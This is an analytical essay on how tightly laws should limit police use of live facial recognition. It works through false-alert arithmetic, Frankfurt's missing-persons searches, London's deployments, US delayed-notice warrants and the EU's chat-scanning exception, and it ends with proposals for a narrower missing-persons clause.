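The best argument for acting quickly is that when a parent calls, police often can't tell whether the child is late or has been kidnapped. This argument doesn't depend on either figure. In the 1997 study, 58% of the murder cases began as ordinary reports of a missing child, often with no sign of a crime. If the law required firm evidence of an abduction before police could search, it would exclude some of the children in greatest danger.

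But if the law required no evidence, then at the American ratio police would start about 10,000 searches for every murder, and in many of the murders the child would already be dead. Legislators therefore have to set a standard between no evidence and near-certain proof. Hanfland and colleagues suggest that police consider the child's age and history and the circumstances of the disappearance. A six-year-old who has vanished from a playground is a much stronger case for a search than a missing sixteen-year-old who has run away and returned five times before.

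Many stereotypical kidnappings also last more than three hours. In 2011 kidnappers held 80% of the victims overnight and took 22% of them at least 50 miles. Station cameras would be most useful when victims were taken that far, if the kidnapper travelled by train. Mobile phones, the internet and similar technology already helped police solve the crimes against two-thirds of the victims.

### How many alerts are right

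Suppose police are looking for one wanted man, and 50,000 people walk past their cameras in a day. The system recognises a wanted person 90% of the time, and it gives a false alert for one in every 10,000 other people. If the man is in the crowd, police should expect 0.9 correct alerts and 5 false ones, so about 15% of the alerts (0.9 out of 5.9) would be correct.

These are averages over many such days. On any particular day there may be no false alerts or ten.

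The alert is strong evidence, even though it is usually wrong. The probability of an alert is 0.9 for the wanted man and 0.0001 for anyone else, so an alert is 9,000 times as likely for him. But the base rate of wanted people in the crowd is low, so before the alert, the odds that a particular passer-by was the man were about 1 to 50,000. By Bayes' rule, the alert multiplies those odds by 9,000, giving 9,000 to 50,000, or a probability of about 15%.

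Police rarely know that the man will come. Suppose he passes this station on only one day in a hundred. Over a hundred days the cameras would give about 500 false alerts and 0.9 correct ones, so about 0.2% of the alerts would be correct. With so many false alerts, an officer might well stop checking them carefully before the man appeared.

The system has the same error rates on the day the man is there as on the other 99, so that result doesn't depend on any flaw in the software.

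### A shorter watchlist or a better tip

Because the software compares each passer-by with every face on the watchlist, twice as many faces should give about twice as many false alerts if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to a list of 1,000 faces, and that only one person on it might pass by. This is how the results change with the length of the list and the chance that the person comes:

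| Faces on the watchlist | Chance the wanted person passes | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Certain | 50 | 0.9 | 2% |
| 1,000 | Certain | 5 | 0.9 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 5 | 0.45 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 99% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 64% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00009 | 2% |

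A longer list doesn't always lower the share of alerts that are correct. If the 9,000 extra people were as likely to pass the cameras as the first 1,000, correct and false alerts would both rise tenfold, and 15% would still be correct. The share falls when police add people who probably aren't nearby, such as suspects from another city.

The bottom rows support the case for a narrow exception. If police search for a single kidnapped child, false alerts almost disappear, and most alerts are correct even if there is only a one-in-a-hundred chance that the child is in the crowd. Critics therefore can't conclude from the rarity of kidnappings that a search for one child must produce mostly false alerts. That happens only if police load thousands of other faces or have almost no idea where the child is.

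Real searches would perform worse than the table shows. Young children are harder to tell apart, as the College of Policing warns, and a child's relatives may look like the child and live near the cameras. Police who badly want to find someone may also lower the threshold.

Better information also lets police scan fewer people. If a witness saw the man board a particular train, officers might need to run the cameras only while 5,000 people leave the station. With the list of 1,000, they would expect 0.5 false alerts and 0.9 correct ones, so 64% of alerts would be right instead of 15%.

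The same calculation works for terrorism. Suppose police had known in advance about all 486 people whom EU countries arrested for terrorism-related offences in 2025, and had put them on one watchlist. If those people were spread evenly among the EU's 450 million residents, a daily crowd of 50,000 would include one of them about once every 19 days. Police would expect roughly 2.4 false alerts and 0.05 correct ones a day, so about 2% of alerts would be correct. In practice, police could raise that share by scanning places where they expected a suspect, but they would also be unaware of many suspects until shortly before the arrest, which would lower it.

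### Error rates measured on the street

London's Metropolitan Police reports a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about 1 in 330,000 faces, which is much lower than 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a crowd of 50,000 would produce 0.15 false alerts, even though the force's watchlists hold thousands of people. If one wanted person were in the crowd and the system still recognised 90% of wanted people, about 86% of alerts would be right. If that person came on only one day in a hundred, about 6% of alerts would be right.

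The British Transport Police's trial at London stations had almost the same false-alert rate but produced no correct alerts, probably because few or no people on the watchlist passed the cameras. The trial produced only one false alert, so the true rate at the stations could have been several times higher or lower.

These street records also can't show how many wanted people the system missed, because nobody knows who walked past unrecognised. Measuring that requires a test with people whose identities are known, such as the one that the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran on the London force's system with volunteers in 2023. At one threshold the system recognised 89% of those on the watchlist. It gave false alerts for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by with 10,000 faces on the list, and about 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 faces, which fits the rule that false alerts grow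 in proportion to the list.

With those results, if a crowd of 50,000 contained one wanted person, about 10% of alerts would be correct with the longer list and 52% with the shorter one. The force's much lower false-alert rate on the street could come from a stricter threshold. If so, the system probably also misses more than 11% of wanted people, and the 86% is a little too high.

Better software or a stricter match threshold can reduce false alerts almost to zero, but neither makes the wanted person more likely to pass the camera. If a kidnapped child has a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing a camera on a given day, and the software never makes a false match, police would still have to scan five million faces over a hundred days to get an average of 0.9 correct alerts. If a tip raised the chance to one in two, they would need to scan about 100,000 for the same result. So the strength of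 evidence an exception requires matters even when the software is excellent.

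## Records of how exceptions are used

At the end of 2024 the German state of Hesse changed its police law to allow live facial recognition, and police in Frankfurt began using it in July 2025. Hesse was the first German state to do this. Its legislators borrowed the EU's wording, so Frankfurt is the best place to see how police use an exception justified by the need to find missing children. Britain and the United States have longer records, but police there work under much wider permissions.

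### One girl found in Frankfurt

GFF's *Large-scale AI-supported video surveillance in Frankfurt city center* reports that the system uses six cameras to watch the Bahnhofsviertel, the district around Frankfurt's main station. GFF, the Society for Civil Rights, is a German group that goes to court over fundamental rights. Euro Security's *AI-supported video analysis* (2025) reports that the state's interior minister presented the technology in August 2025 with the stated aim of helping police search for missing people.

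Hesse adopted only some of the exceptions the EU allows. Its police may search for missing people, victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and people who threaten a terrorist attack. They may not search for someone merely because he is suspected of a past murder or robbery. A judge has to approve each search, though there is a 24-hour emergency procedure like the EU's, according to a paper of the state parliament, the Hessischer Landtag.

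On 16 October 2025 police announced that the system had located a missing 16-year-old girl in an acute psychological crisis and that officers had taken her into care. *AI Facial Recognition Helps Rescue Missing Teen in Frankfurt*, an OECD entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the press coverage. The tabloid Bild wrote that AI had rescued her from Frankfurt's "drug swamp", and a local newspaper called the search the system's first success.

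Hessische Landesregierung's *Sieben-Punkte-Plan für das Frankfurter Bahnhofsviertel* (2026), the state government's progress report on the district, mentions only one person found by facial recognition, the girl. Just before describing her case, the government reports that police identified almost 800 suspects in the district in 2025, up from just under 700 in 2024, and credits the increase to more video cameras. That figure is not a count of people found by the AI, since Hesse's law doesn't let police use live facial recognition to look for drug dealers or pickpockets, the plan's main targets.

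The girl's rescue is good evidence that the technology can find a missing person, and a patrol officer can't memorise the face of everyone police are looking for. But police had carried out more than 800 operations to check people in the district in about a year, so an officer might have come across her anyway.

Her case would probably also fit the federal police's much narrower exception, which requires evidence that a missing person is in serious danger. So her rescue supports having an exception, but it doesn't help justify searches for missing people when there is no sign that they are in danger.

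### Who counts as missing

One of the six cameras points at the entrance of Doña Carmen, an advice centre for sex workers. In December 2025 GFF and the centre filed a lawsuit against the surveillance in Frankfurt's administrative court. GFF argues in the April 2026 statement of claim that Hesse's exception reaches far beyond people in danger. Police can search for anyone they have recorded as missing in their database if they can show that searching this way is strictly necessary.

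Police record an adult as missing in that database if the person has left their usual surroundings, nobody knows where they are, and facts suggest a danger to their life or health. For anyone under 18, the first two conditions are enough. Minors may not decide where they live, so police assume they are in danger until inquiries suggest otherwise.

As a result, the register includes many children whom nobody would describe as abducted by a stranger. At the start of 2026, about two-thirds of the registered children aged 13 or under were unaccompanied refugees, repeat runaways, or children whom one parent had taken from the other. The Federal Criminal Police Office, which publishes these figures, says children in custody disputes are usually in no danger, because they are with an adult they are close to. It says unaccompanied refugees most often disappear because they have left their assigned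 accommodation to join family or friends abroad, or to go home. Unsolved cases also stay on the register, some for decades.

Under Hesse's wording, police could apply to scan a crowd for a 17-year-old who has left a refugee shelter to join his uncle in Sweden, whether he disappeared this morning or three years ago.

GFF's argument is weaker for adults. One of its examples of people the law could reach is an adult who has deliberately cut off contact with everyone. But police shouldn't put that person on the register without evidence of danger, so the link to the register gives some protection that the EU's words "missing persons" do not. However, this protection comes from a police working rule, which the police could change without asking parliament.

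The police replied in December 2025 that a search for a missing minor always serves to protect the child from abuse, exploitation and other serious harm. In their assessment of the system's risks, they assume that any missing minor is in concrete danger, because minors are physically and intellectually weaker than adults. GFF answers that the law lists missing people separately from victims of abduction and sexual exploitation, and that the separate category would be unnecessary if every missing minor were a likely victim.

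The objection to the wording is reasonable, but the police are right that a first report often doesn't reveal how much danger a child is in. Their argument weakens over the following hours and days as officers learn more. If the 17-year-old's uncle tells them that the boy has arrived safely, they no longer need to assume he is in danger. Hesse's legislators could have allowed a presumption of danger for the first day or two and required evidence after that, but they set no limit.

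The two sides also disagree about whether police could use a gentler method. GFF suggests locating the missing person's mobile phone, which affects one person instead of everyone on the street. Police object that this interferes with the secrecy of telecommunications and that the person may not have a phone with them. Locating the phone would probably work for most teenagers, although a runaway who doesn't want to be found can switch it off.

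This makes the judge very important, because Hesse's law refers to the AI Act's rule on approval, which requires a judge to find each search necessary and proportionate. A conscientious judge could refuse to allow a scan of thousands of people to find the boy on his way to Sweden. GFF doubts that the words "strictly necessary" help much. Writing about the terrorism clause, it points out that they concern whether police have another way to find the person, not whether the reason for the search is serious enough. But proportionality does cover seriousness, so GFF's objection applies better to Hesse's own wording than to the EU rule, which a judge must also follow.

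### Restraint that the law doesn't require

In March 2026 the police cited the number of court applications and searches they had made as evidence that they were using the power restrictively. GFF doesn't dispute that their use has been restrained, but argues that this is no evidence of how they will use the power later, since the law allows much more than they have done so far.

Some of the limits are the police's own choices. They say the pilot concentrates on missing minors and people who pose a terrorist threat, but in their risk assessment they reserve the right to search for the other groups in the law. For each search, officers also choose how similar two faces must be before the system reports a match.

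The time limit in Frankfurt is much looser than the federal police's 72 hours per court order. According to the police's risk assessment, an order in Frankfurt can last up to three months, and a court can extend it by another three. Suppose police spend 90 days looking for one child at cameras that 50,000 people pass each day, and the system makes one false match for every ten million comparisons. They should expect about half a false alert over the whole period, but they would scan 4.5 million faces, many of them repeat scans of the same commuters. A long search for one person therefore causes few mistaken stops, and its main drawback is the continued scanning of passers-by.

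Police delete a person's data within seconds if they don't match. But Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided in 2018, in a case about automatic number plate checks, that checking people in this way interferes with their rights even if the police immediately delete the data of everyone who isn't wanted. The interference can be lawful, but the state has to justify it.

An administrative rule requires the police to tell Hesse's data protection commissioner about each use. But according to GFF, no Hessian law requires reports on live searches to parliament or the public, although such reports are required for several other kinds of secret surveillance. People in the district can't tell when the facial recognition is on. A regular public count of the searches, the people found and why they were missing would show whether the police use the searches as sparingly as they say, and it wouldn't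 need to identify anybody.

GFF says the police have already extended the facial recognition system to two more places in Frankfurt's city centre. But the interior ministry says the new police cameras on the Zeil, the main shopping street, use no AI, according to Particle News' *Frankfurt activates new police cameras on Zeil*.

GFF has not reported a ruling in its case. It wants the administrative court to send the question to the Federal Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the AI Act's rules. One question it proposes is whether Hesse may let police start without a judge's permission whenever waiting would endanger the success of the search, since the EU rule allows this only when getting permission first is impossible. The Green Party's group in the state parliament has separately asked Hesse's own constitutional court to review parts of the police law, including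 the provisions on live recognition (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen im Hessischen Landtag, *Normenkontrollantrag*, 2025). Lower Saxony, Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein have introduced similar bills, so a decision about Frankfurt could affect several other police forces.

### Britain's general permission

Britain has no ban on live facial recognition and therefore no list of exceptions. *Live Facial Recognition*, a page on the website of London's Metropolitan Police, describes the purposes as preventing and detecting crime, finding wanted criminals, safeguarding vulnerable people and protecting people from harm. These purposes seem broad enough to cover almost any police operation.

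London's results look very different from Frankfurt's. According to the London force's annual report, its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. Police made 962 arrests, about one for every 3,300 faces scanned. Most alerts that didn't lead to an arrest were still correct matches, presumably because police can also stop people for routine checks if they are allowed to monitor them.

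The British government has also used serious crimes as its examples, but different ones. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, "including suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault". The announcement does not mention missing children or terrorist attacks, which dominated the debate in Brussels. It quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, in support, but even he talks about catching criminals in general.

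These examples are closer to ordinary police work than a search for a child taken by a stranger, since sexual assault is common. But the word "including" leaves unclear how many of the 173 people were wanted for these crimes, which could be three or 150. The force's public log doesn't give the number either, because its labels don't show whom officers were seeking.

Supporters of broad powers can reply that police are entitled to arrest a wanted shoplifter who failed to appear in court, and that the British government, unlike the EU, never promised to confine the technology to the worst crimes. This is a reasonable defence, and it would be stronger if officials made it openly and gave the numbers for each offence. Voters who picture a rapist when they think about the 173 arrests might like the tool less if they pictured the typical arrest.

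The announcement's other example is the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, where police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or the rules of the register. The other 79, or 92%, had presumably done nothing wrong that day, since being on the register doesn't make it a crime to attend a street festival. Many people will think such checks are worthwhile. But they are a way to supervise known offenders, not to find wanted people, so a law that allowed only searches for fugitives would not cover them.

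The government now plans a specific law under which police could use facial recognition only when "officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". The plan, which followed a public consultation, also includes a legal code of practice, independent tests for bias, and a new watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The government is also paying to triple the number of vans that carry the cameras.

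How much the new condition restrains police depends on whether it applies to the watchlist as a whole or to each person on it. The London force used a watchlist of 17,905 faces at Tottenham Court Road station in April 2026. If each of those people had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing the cameras that day, police would expect three or four of them, and the chance of at least one coming would be about 97%. Officers could therefore honestly believe that wanted people might be present at almost any busy place in London, so a condition applied to the whole list would rule out very little. If officers needed a reason to expect each person on the list, they would have to remove most of the names.

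### Secret searches after September 11

Delayed-notice warrants in the United States are an older example of a power that legislators wrote into law in response to terrorism but didn't limit to terrorism. American police who search a home with a warrant normally have to tell the owner at the time or leave a copy of the warrant behind. With a delayed-notice warrant, sometimes called a "sneak and peek" warrant, they can enter secretly and tell the owner weeks later. Some federal appeals courts had allowed this before 2001. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, wrote it into federal law for the whole country.

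A judge may delay the notice if telling the owner at once could endanger somebody's life, let a suspect flee or lead to the destruction of evidence, for example. The provision applies to investigations of any federal crime. The Patriot Act's sunset clause did not cover it, so Congress never had to vote to keep it.

In 2006 Congress required the federal courts to report each year on how often judges received these requests and for which crimes. The reports of the Administrative Office of the US Courts include these figures, which count requests for extensions as well as for new warrants:

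| Year to September | All requests | Terrorism | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 763 | 3 (0.4%) | About two-thirds |
| 2010 | 3,970 | 37 (0.9%) | 3,034 (76%) |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 31 (0.5%) | 5,093 (75%) |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 51 (0.5%) | 9,401 (84%) |

Congress passed the clause after September 11, but the attacks were a poor guide to whose homes police would search. Requests rose almost fifteenfold in five years, and terrorism accounted for less than 1% of them each year.

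Senator Russ Feingold, the only senator to vote against the Patriot Act, raised the 2008 figures at a hearing in 2009. David Kris, a senior Justice Department official, answered that the power was meant for criminal cases, so he wasn't surprised to see it used in drug cases. Feingold replied that Congress had passed it in a rush after a terrorist attack.

Both were right. The clause covered drug cases from the first day, so police didn't stretch it by using it for them. But it was broader than the kind of attack that had helped it pass Congress, and legislators could have limited it to terrorism.

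Kris's answer also shows that the figures are incomplete. Agents investigating foreign terrorists can often get permission for a secret search from a special intelligence court instead, and the reports on delayed-notice warrants don't include those searches. The table therefore understates how often the government secretly searches the homes of suspected terrorists, but it is still a fair record of how this clause was used.

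The low share doesn't show that the clause is useless against terrorism either. Suppose police conduct 50 terrorism investigations and 90,000 drug investigations in a year, and request a secret search in every terrorism investigation and in a tenth of the drug investigations. Terrorism would make up only 50 of 9,050 requests, or about 0.6%. A power that covers both a rare crime and a common one will nearly always be used mostly for the common one. Legislators can predict this from crime counts before they vote.

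The same reasoning applies to Frankfurt, where the law covers both abducted and missing children. If police ask to search for missing minors in proportion to the register, most of the searches will be for runaways and refugees. This would follow from putting a common situation and a rare one in the same clause, and wouldn't be an abuse of the law.

### What the logs leave out

Arrest counts don't include any crimes the cameras deterred. The Home Office reports that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. The cameras may have helped, by putting offenders in custody or by deterring others, but the Home Office doesn't compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras. If crime had fallen by 8% in those places, the cameras could explain only 2.5 percentage points of the drop. Much violence against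 women also happens at home, where street cameras can reduce it only indirectly.

Deterrence is even harder to detect for the crimes that people cite to justify exceptions. If cameras cut kidnappings by strangers in a city from one every ten years to one every twenty, it would take many decades to notice the difference.

Cameras can also deter people from seeking help. Juanita Henning, a spokesperson for Doña Carmen, says women who come to the centre for advice feel intimidated by the constant surveillance. Some of them are victims of sexual exploitation, one of the groups Hesse's exception is supposed to help. Police say they have permanently blacked out the entrance in the camera's picture, but the claimants say the black bar covers the wrong door. Neither side has published a count of the women who have stopped coming, and the police logs couldn't provide one.

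A log also doesn't show what would have happened without the deployments. Some of the 962 people arrested in London would have been caught at home within a week, and others would have evaded arrest for years. A record of searches that police wanted to make but that the law or a judge prevented would help to show the downside of a narrow exception. The London force has fewer such refusals to record, since nobody outside the police has to approve its deployments.

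The most important thing the log omits is the value of a rescue. Suppose that police scan 200,000 people and find a missing girl, that she would have had a 1 in 20 chance of dying if nobody had found her, and that police had an even chance of finding her in time by other means. The search then prevented one-fortieth of a death on average, or one death for every eight million scans. Many people would accept that, since each scan lasts a moment and most of the data disappears within seconds. If the girl had been staying safely with a friend, and her chance of dying had been 1 in 20,000, it would take eight billion scans to save a life. In both cases the log would record one search and one missing girl found.

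## Ways to tie an exception to how often the threat occurs

Legislators who want an exception to match the threat they had in mind can change its wording, the application for each search, the records police keep, or the date on which the power ends. Governments have tried most of these, usually in a weak form. The EU's permission for companies to scan private messages combined several of them and still went wrong.

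### A purpose that police can count

"Missing persons" is a poor category for an exception because most missing people are runaways. Anyone who checked the number of missing people before voting on Hesse's clause would have learned little about how often someone is in enough danger to justify scanning a crowd. If a clause covers only people whose lives are in danger, based on specific facts, the number of cases is a much more useful guide, as long as police record them separately. Germany's new federal police law already has a limit of this kind. But German police say that they fear a crime or an accident in "a very small share" of missing-child cases, which is too imprecise to plan a law around.

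The limit is also easy to get round, because an officer can nearly always find something alarming to write about a sixteen-year-old alone in a city at night. A presumption of danger can also make the limit meaningless. Police in Hesse assume that every missing minor is in concrete danger, and if a court accepted this, a clause for people in danger would still cover every runaway under 18.

A strict definition has drawbacks too, because police often can't tell from a first report how much danger a child is in. The clause could let them presume danger for a day or two, since they have usually spoken to the child's family and friends by then.

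### Odds on the application form

Under the AI Act, a judge has to consider how probable the harm is, but police don't have to estimate how likely the person they want is to walk past the cameras. An application could state that chance, along with how many faces police expect to scan and how many false alerts they expect. False alerts are the easiest of these to estimate because police can take the error rate from independent tests, and a search for one face should produce almost none.

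Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, suggest how officials could use such figures. They adapt a rule from weather forecasting that works like the test for the ticking bomb: a precaution is worthwhile if its cost, divided by the loss it would prevent, is less than the probability of that loss. For facial recognition, the cost is the privacy that passers-by lose, and the loss is the harm that might follow if police don't find the person. Police have a weaker case for using the cameras if the person is unlikely to appear, the system is unreliable, or the search lasts for weeks.

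The framework is a good list of what to consider, but its numbers are guesses. For two London trials in 2018 and 2019, Negri and colleagues set the chance of appearance at 0.3 because police had chosen the names by area. The second trial, in Romford, had a watchlist of 1,996 names. If each person had a 30% chance of walking past, about 600 would have done so, yet the system reported 13 matches and police made three arrests. So 0.3 makes sense only as the chance that at least one person on the list would come, which is a much weaker reason to scan 10,100 people.

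The balance between privacy and harm is also a matter of judgement. In one of their examples, a society relaxed about facial recognition would approve a search for a terrorist at an airport or stadium if there were a 25% chance that he would appear, while a stricter society would require a 75% chance.

Police might also write down whatever number gets the search approved. Comparing their estimates with the results would eventually expose this, but a force that looks for kidnapped children might apply only a few times a year. Suppose officers always claim a 1 in 10 chance that the child will pass the cameras, and the system recognises 90% of the children who do. If the claims were accurate, there would still be about a 6% chance that 30 searches in a row found nobody, so it could take a decade to show that a force was exaggerating. An estimate would still help when the judge decides, because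 a judge who reads "1 in 500" can ask why police want to scan 150,000 people.

### Logs that give the reason

The yearly American reports on delayed-notice warrants, which list requests by type of crime, are the best existing example of a log by purpose.

The AI Act's reporting duties are weaker. Police notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, of each use. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes totals. The reports must include the number of requests that judges or independent authorities decided and the results, but not the objective of each search. A reader might therefore learn that judges approved 90 of 100 requests without learning whether any of the 90 concerned a kidnapped child. Member states could require reports to include the objectives in their national laws.

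A good entry would record the reason when police apply and add the outcome later, including whether the person was really in danger. In a state with one search a year, the published details might identify the child. Publishing a national total, or waiting a year or two to publish, would reduce that risk.

In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on the storage of phone and internet records, told legislators to be more cautious about new storage duties in view of all the data already collected. The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel developed this into the idea of an overall account of surveillance (*Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*), and the coalition that took office in 2021 promised to draw one up. Such an account would show the combined extent of powers that each look small in separate logs. But someone would have to decide how many located phones count as much as one scanned crowd.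 The account would also measure only surveillance, so legislators would still need to count the threats separately.

### An expiry date, and what happened to message scanning

A sunset clause makes legislators decide again whether to keep an exception, ideally after looking at the evidence. EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, but in 2021 legislators created a temporary exception that let companies scan messages and webmail for images of child sexual abuse and signs of adults grooming children. The software compares each picture with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and some companies also use AI to find new images or suspicious conversations. Scanning is voluntary, and companies don't need a suspect or a judge's approval.

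Illegal images make up a small share of what companies scan, but the total number is large. About one in 370,000 items Microsoft scanned worldwide was a match, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). LinkedIn scanned at least 49 million pictures and videos from the EU in 2023 and 2024 and found three illegal ones. Meta found about 5.1 million items involving EU users in the same period.

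In principle, the exception was easy to evaluate. Companies had to report their volumes, cases and error rates every year. Governments had to count the reports they received, the children they identified and the people they convicted, and the Commission had to assess whether the exception was proportionate. The 2024 extension also required companies to present their information clearly enough for authorities to compile comparable statistics, according to To Vima's *EU extends measure for SMS services to combat child sex abuse*.

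The figures that arrived were too poor to show how many children police identified because of scanning, or how many convictions it led to. Companies didn't use the standard form, arguing that it came too late. Portugal sent no count of reports for any year. Poland counted 117 reports in 2023, while the American centre that collects companies' reports listed 108,800 for Poland that year. Germany's figure of more than 19,000 identified children in 2024 could include children whose abuse had no connection to the internet.

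The error rates aren't comparable either. Google used human reviewers to check what its software had flagged. Meta counted only items it restored after an appeal, which leaves out everyone it wrongly flagged who didn't appeal. Microsoft didn't have enough data to calculate a rate.

The Commission called the data "insufficient" to settle whether the exception was proportionate. It also refused to apply a numerical standard based on the number of children rescued, because abuse damages a child's life so seriously. It still concluded that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, argues in *Chat control evaluation report* that legislators shouldn't make an exception permanent based on such a report. He is right that missing evidence shouldn't count in favour of a power, especially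 when governments that wanted to keep it had failed to collect the evidence.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exception by two years. Parliament backed a shorter extension, to August 2027, with a narrower scope, according to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* (2026). Talks with the governments broke down on 16 March 2026, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reported, and the exception lapsed on 3 April. The Internet Watch Foundation reported that a coalition it belongs to, made up of more than 80 children's groups, complained that children were suffering because of political failures. In *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026), EDRi blamed governments and the Commission for refusing to change their positions on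 safeguards.

The legal gap could have shown how much police relied on scanning. But Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026), even though lawyers saw a greater risk of legal challenges (Tar, 2026, *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’*). So the expiry changed the law but did little for the privacy of people's messages.

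Legislators revived the exception in July. Members of the European Parliament needed an absolute majority of 360 votes to reject or amend the governments' text at that stage, according to the Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). They amended it to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records that the governments accepted the change on 23 July. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt.

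To support the revival, the Commission said that reports of newly created abuse material had risen more than 200-fold in three years and reports of grooming twelvefold, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026). Increases that large probably reflect a real change, but the number of reports also depends on how hard companies look. The total number of reports concerning the EU fell from 1.5 million in 2022 to 0.95 million in 2024, partly because messaging services adopted encryption and stopped looking.

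The expiry date gave Parliament the leverage to win a narrower exception, but it didn't make renewal depend on evidence. The new version may have the same problem. Its text, in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), gives the Commission 18 months from the law's entry into force to evaluate it, so the evaluation may not arrive until late January 2028, about two months before the exception expires on 3 April. Governments also face no penalty if they send no statistics.

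Legislators may not wait for the evaluation, because they are already negotiating a permanent law. Talks in September ended without a deal (Breyer, 2026, *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*). Parliament's negotiators insist that companies search only individual users' messages, with a judge's permission, and only for known material. In late November the Irish presidency of the Council still hoped to finish on 8 December (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

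A stronger sunset clause would specify the figures that legislators need, require them at least a year before the vote, and end the power in any country that failed to report them. This would be fairer than ending the power everywhere, because one country's carelessness could then deprive the others of a useful power. The rule would work well for police powers, because the police who want the power also keep the records.

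### A number that suspends the power

A numerical trigger takes effect without a vote. For example, a law could require police to get a judge's approval before searching if fewer than 40% of the people they had searched for turned out to be in danger. The AI Act, Hesse's police law and the American warrant provision have no such trigger. If Congress had required terrorism cases to make up even 5% of the warrant power's uses, the 2008 figures would have fallen short.

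Health law offers a precedent. In April 2021 Germany tied night-time curfews and other restrictions to each district's infection count. They began automatically when the seven-day count exceeded 100 new infections per 100,000 people for three days in a row. They ended when the count stayed lower for long enough, so nobody had to admit a mistake to end them. However, the count depended partly on how many people took a test.

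Triggers also work badly when there are few searches. Suppose, in the long run, half of the people police search for are in danger, and police carry out ten searches a year. In about one year in six, three or fewer of the ten people would be in danger, and the trigger would punish police for bad luck. Combining several years of searches makes this less likely but delays the response to real misuse.

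Police can manipulate the count by describing more people as being in danger. The best safeguard is to have an outsider, such as the data protection commissioner, read a random sample of files after the searches end and decide whether the danger was real. That should catch careless labelling. It works less well against an officer who writes the file with the reviewer in mind, because the reviewer sees only what the officer recorded. Police close to the limit might also avoid a justified search because they aren't sure how it would count, so reaching the limit should suspend only the emergency procedure and leave police free to ask a judge for permission.

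### How many deaths a power has to prevent

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart devised a way to test a security measure without knowing how many attacks it prevents. They calculate how many it would have to prevent to be worth its cost, and readers can judge whether that number is plausible. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they found that the extra American spending on domestic security since September 11 would have to stop more than four attacks a day, each about as large as the failed 2010 Times Square car bombing.

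The same test can be applied to missing-persons searches, using invented figures. A country spends €10 million a year on cameras, staff and court applications, and police carry out 200 searches, each of which scans 150,000 people. Each scan counts as a harm of 5 cents and each death prevented as a benefit of €5 million. False alerts are too rare to matter. Each search costs €57,500, including €7,500 for the harm to passers-by. The searches break even if police prevent one death in every 87 searches, or 2.3 deaths a year.

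Suppose also that the missing person has a 1 in 10 chance of passing the cameras, that the system recognises 90% of those who do, and that police would have found half of them in time anyway. A search would then save 4.5% of the people who would otherwise have died. To break even, police would have to search for people who had, on average, a 26% chance of dying. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions:

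| Change to the assumptions | Chance of dying at which a search breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Police already have cameras, so they spend only €2 million a year | 8% |
| Each scan is a harm of 50 cents | 56% |
| The person has a 1 in 2 chance of passing | 5% |
| The person has a 1 in 100 chance of passing | None is high enough |

The weakest assumption is the price of a scan, because some people wouldn't mind being scanned and others would refuse at any price. The calculation also counts only prevented deaths as a benefit, so it undervalues finding a girl who is being abused.

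Even so, it shows why rarity matters. If half the people police searched for would otherwise die, each search would do €105,000 of good after subtracting the harm to passers-by. Police would need about 95 such searches a year to justify the €10 million. If there were only 20, the system would not be worth its cost, and police would have good reason to ask to use it for more purposes. Equipment that police borrow for a few days, or already own, therefore suits a rare threat better than cameras installed specially for it.

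Defenders of a power often reply that logs don't record the crimes it deters. The test can count a deterred murder the same as one that police stop. If strangers abduct and kill about five children a year in the country, cameras at a few stations would have to deter nearly half of these murders to prevent 2.3 deaths. This argument fails if the power has existed for a long time, because the cameras may already be keeping the count low. Researchers would then need to compare similar places with and without cameras.

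### A narrower missing-persons clause

A version of the AI Act's missing-persons exception that uses these devices might read:

1. Police may use live facial recognition to find a specific missing person if specific facts suggest that the person's life is in danger or that they face serious physical harm. This applies whether national law treats the search as a criminal or an administrative matter.
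2. For a child under 14, an unexplained disappearance is enough for the first 48 hours, unless police have reason to think that the child is with a relative or has run away.
3. The application must estimate the chance that the person will pass the cameras, the number of people police will scan and the number of false alerts, and give reasons.
4. The watchlist may contain only the missing person and anyone suspected of abducting them. A court order lasts up to 72 hours, and each renewal needs new facts.
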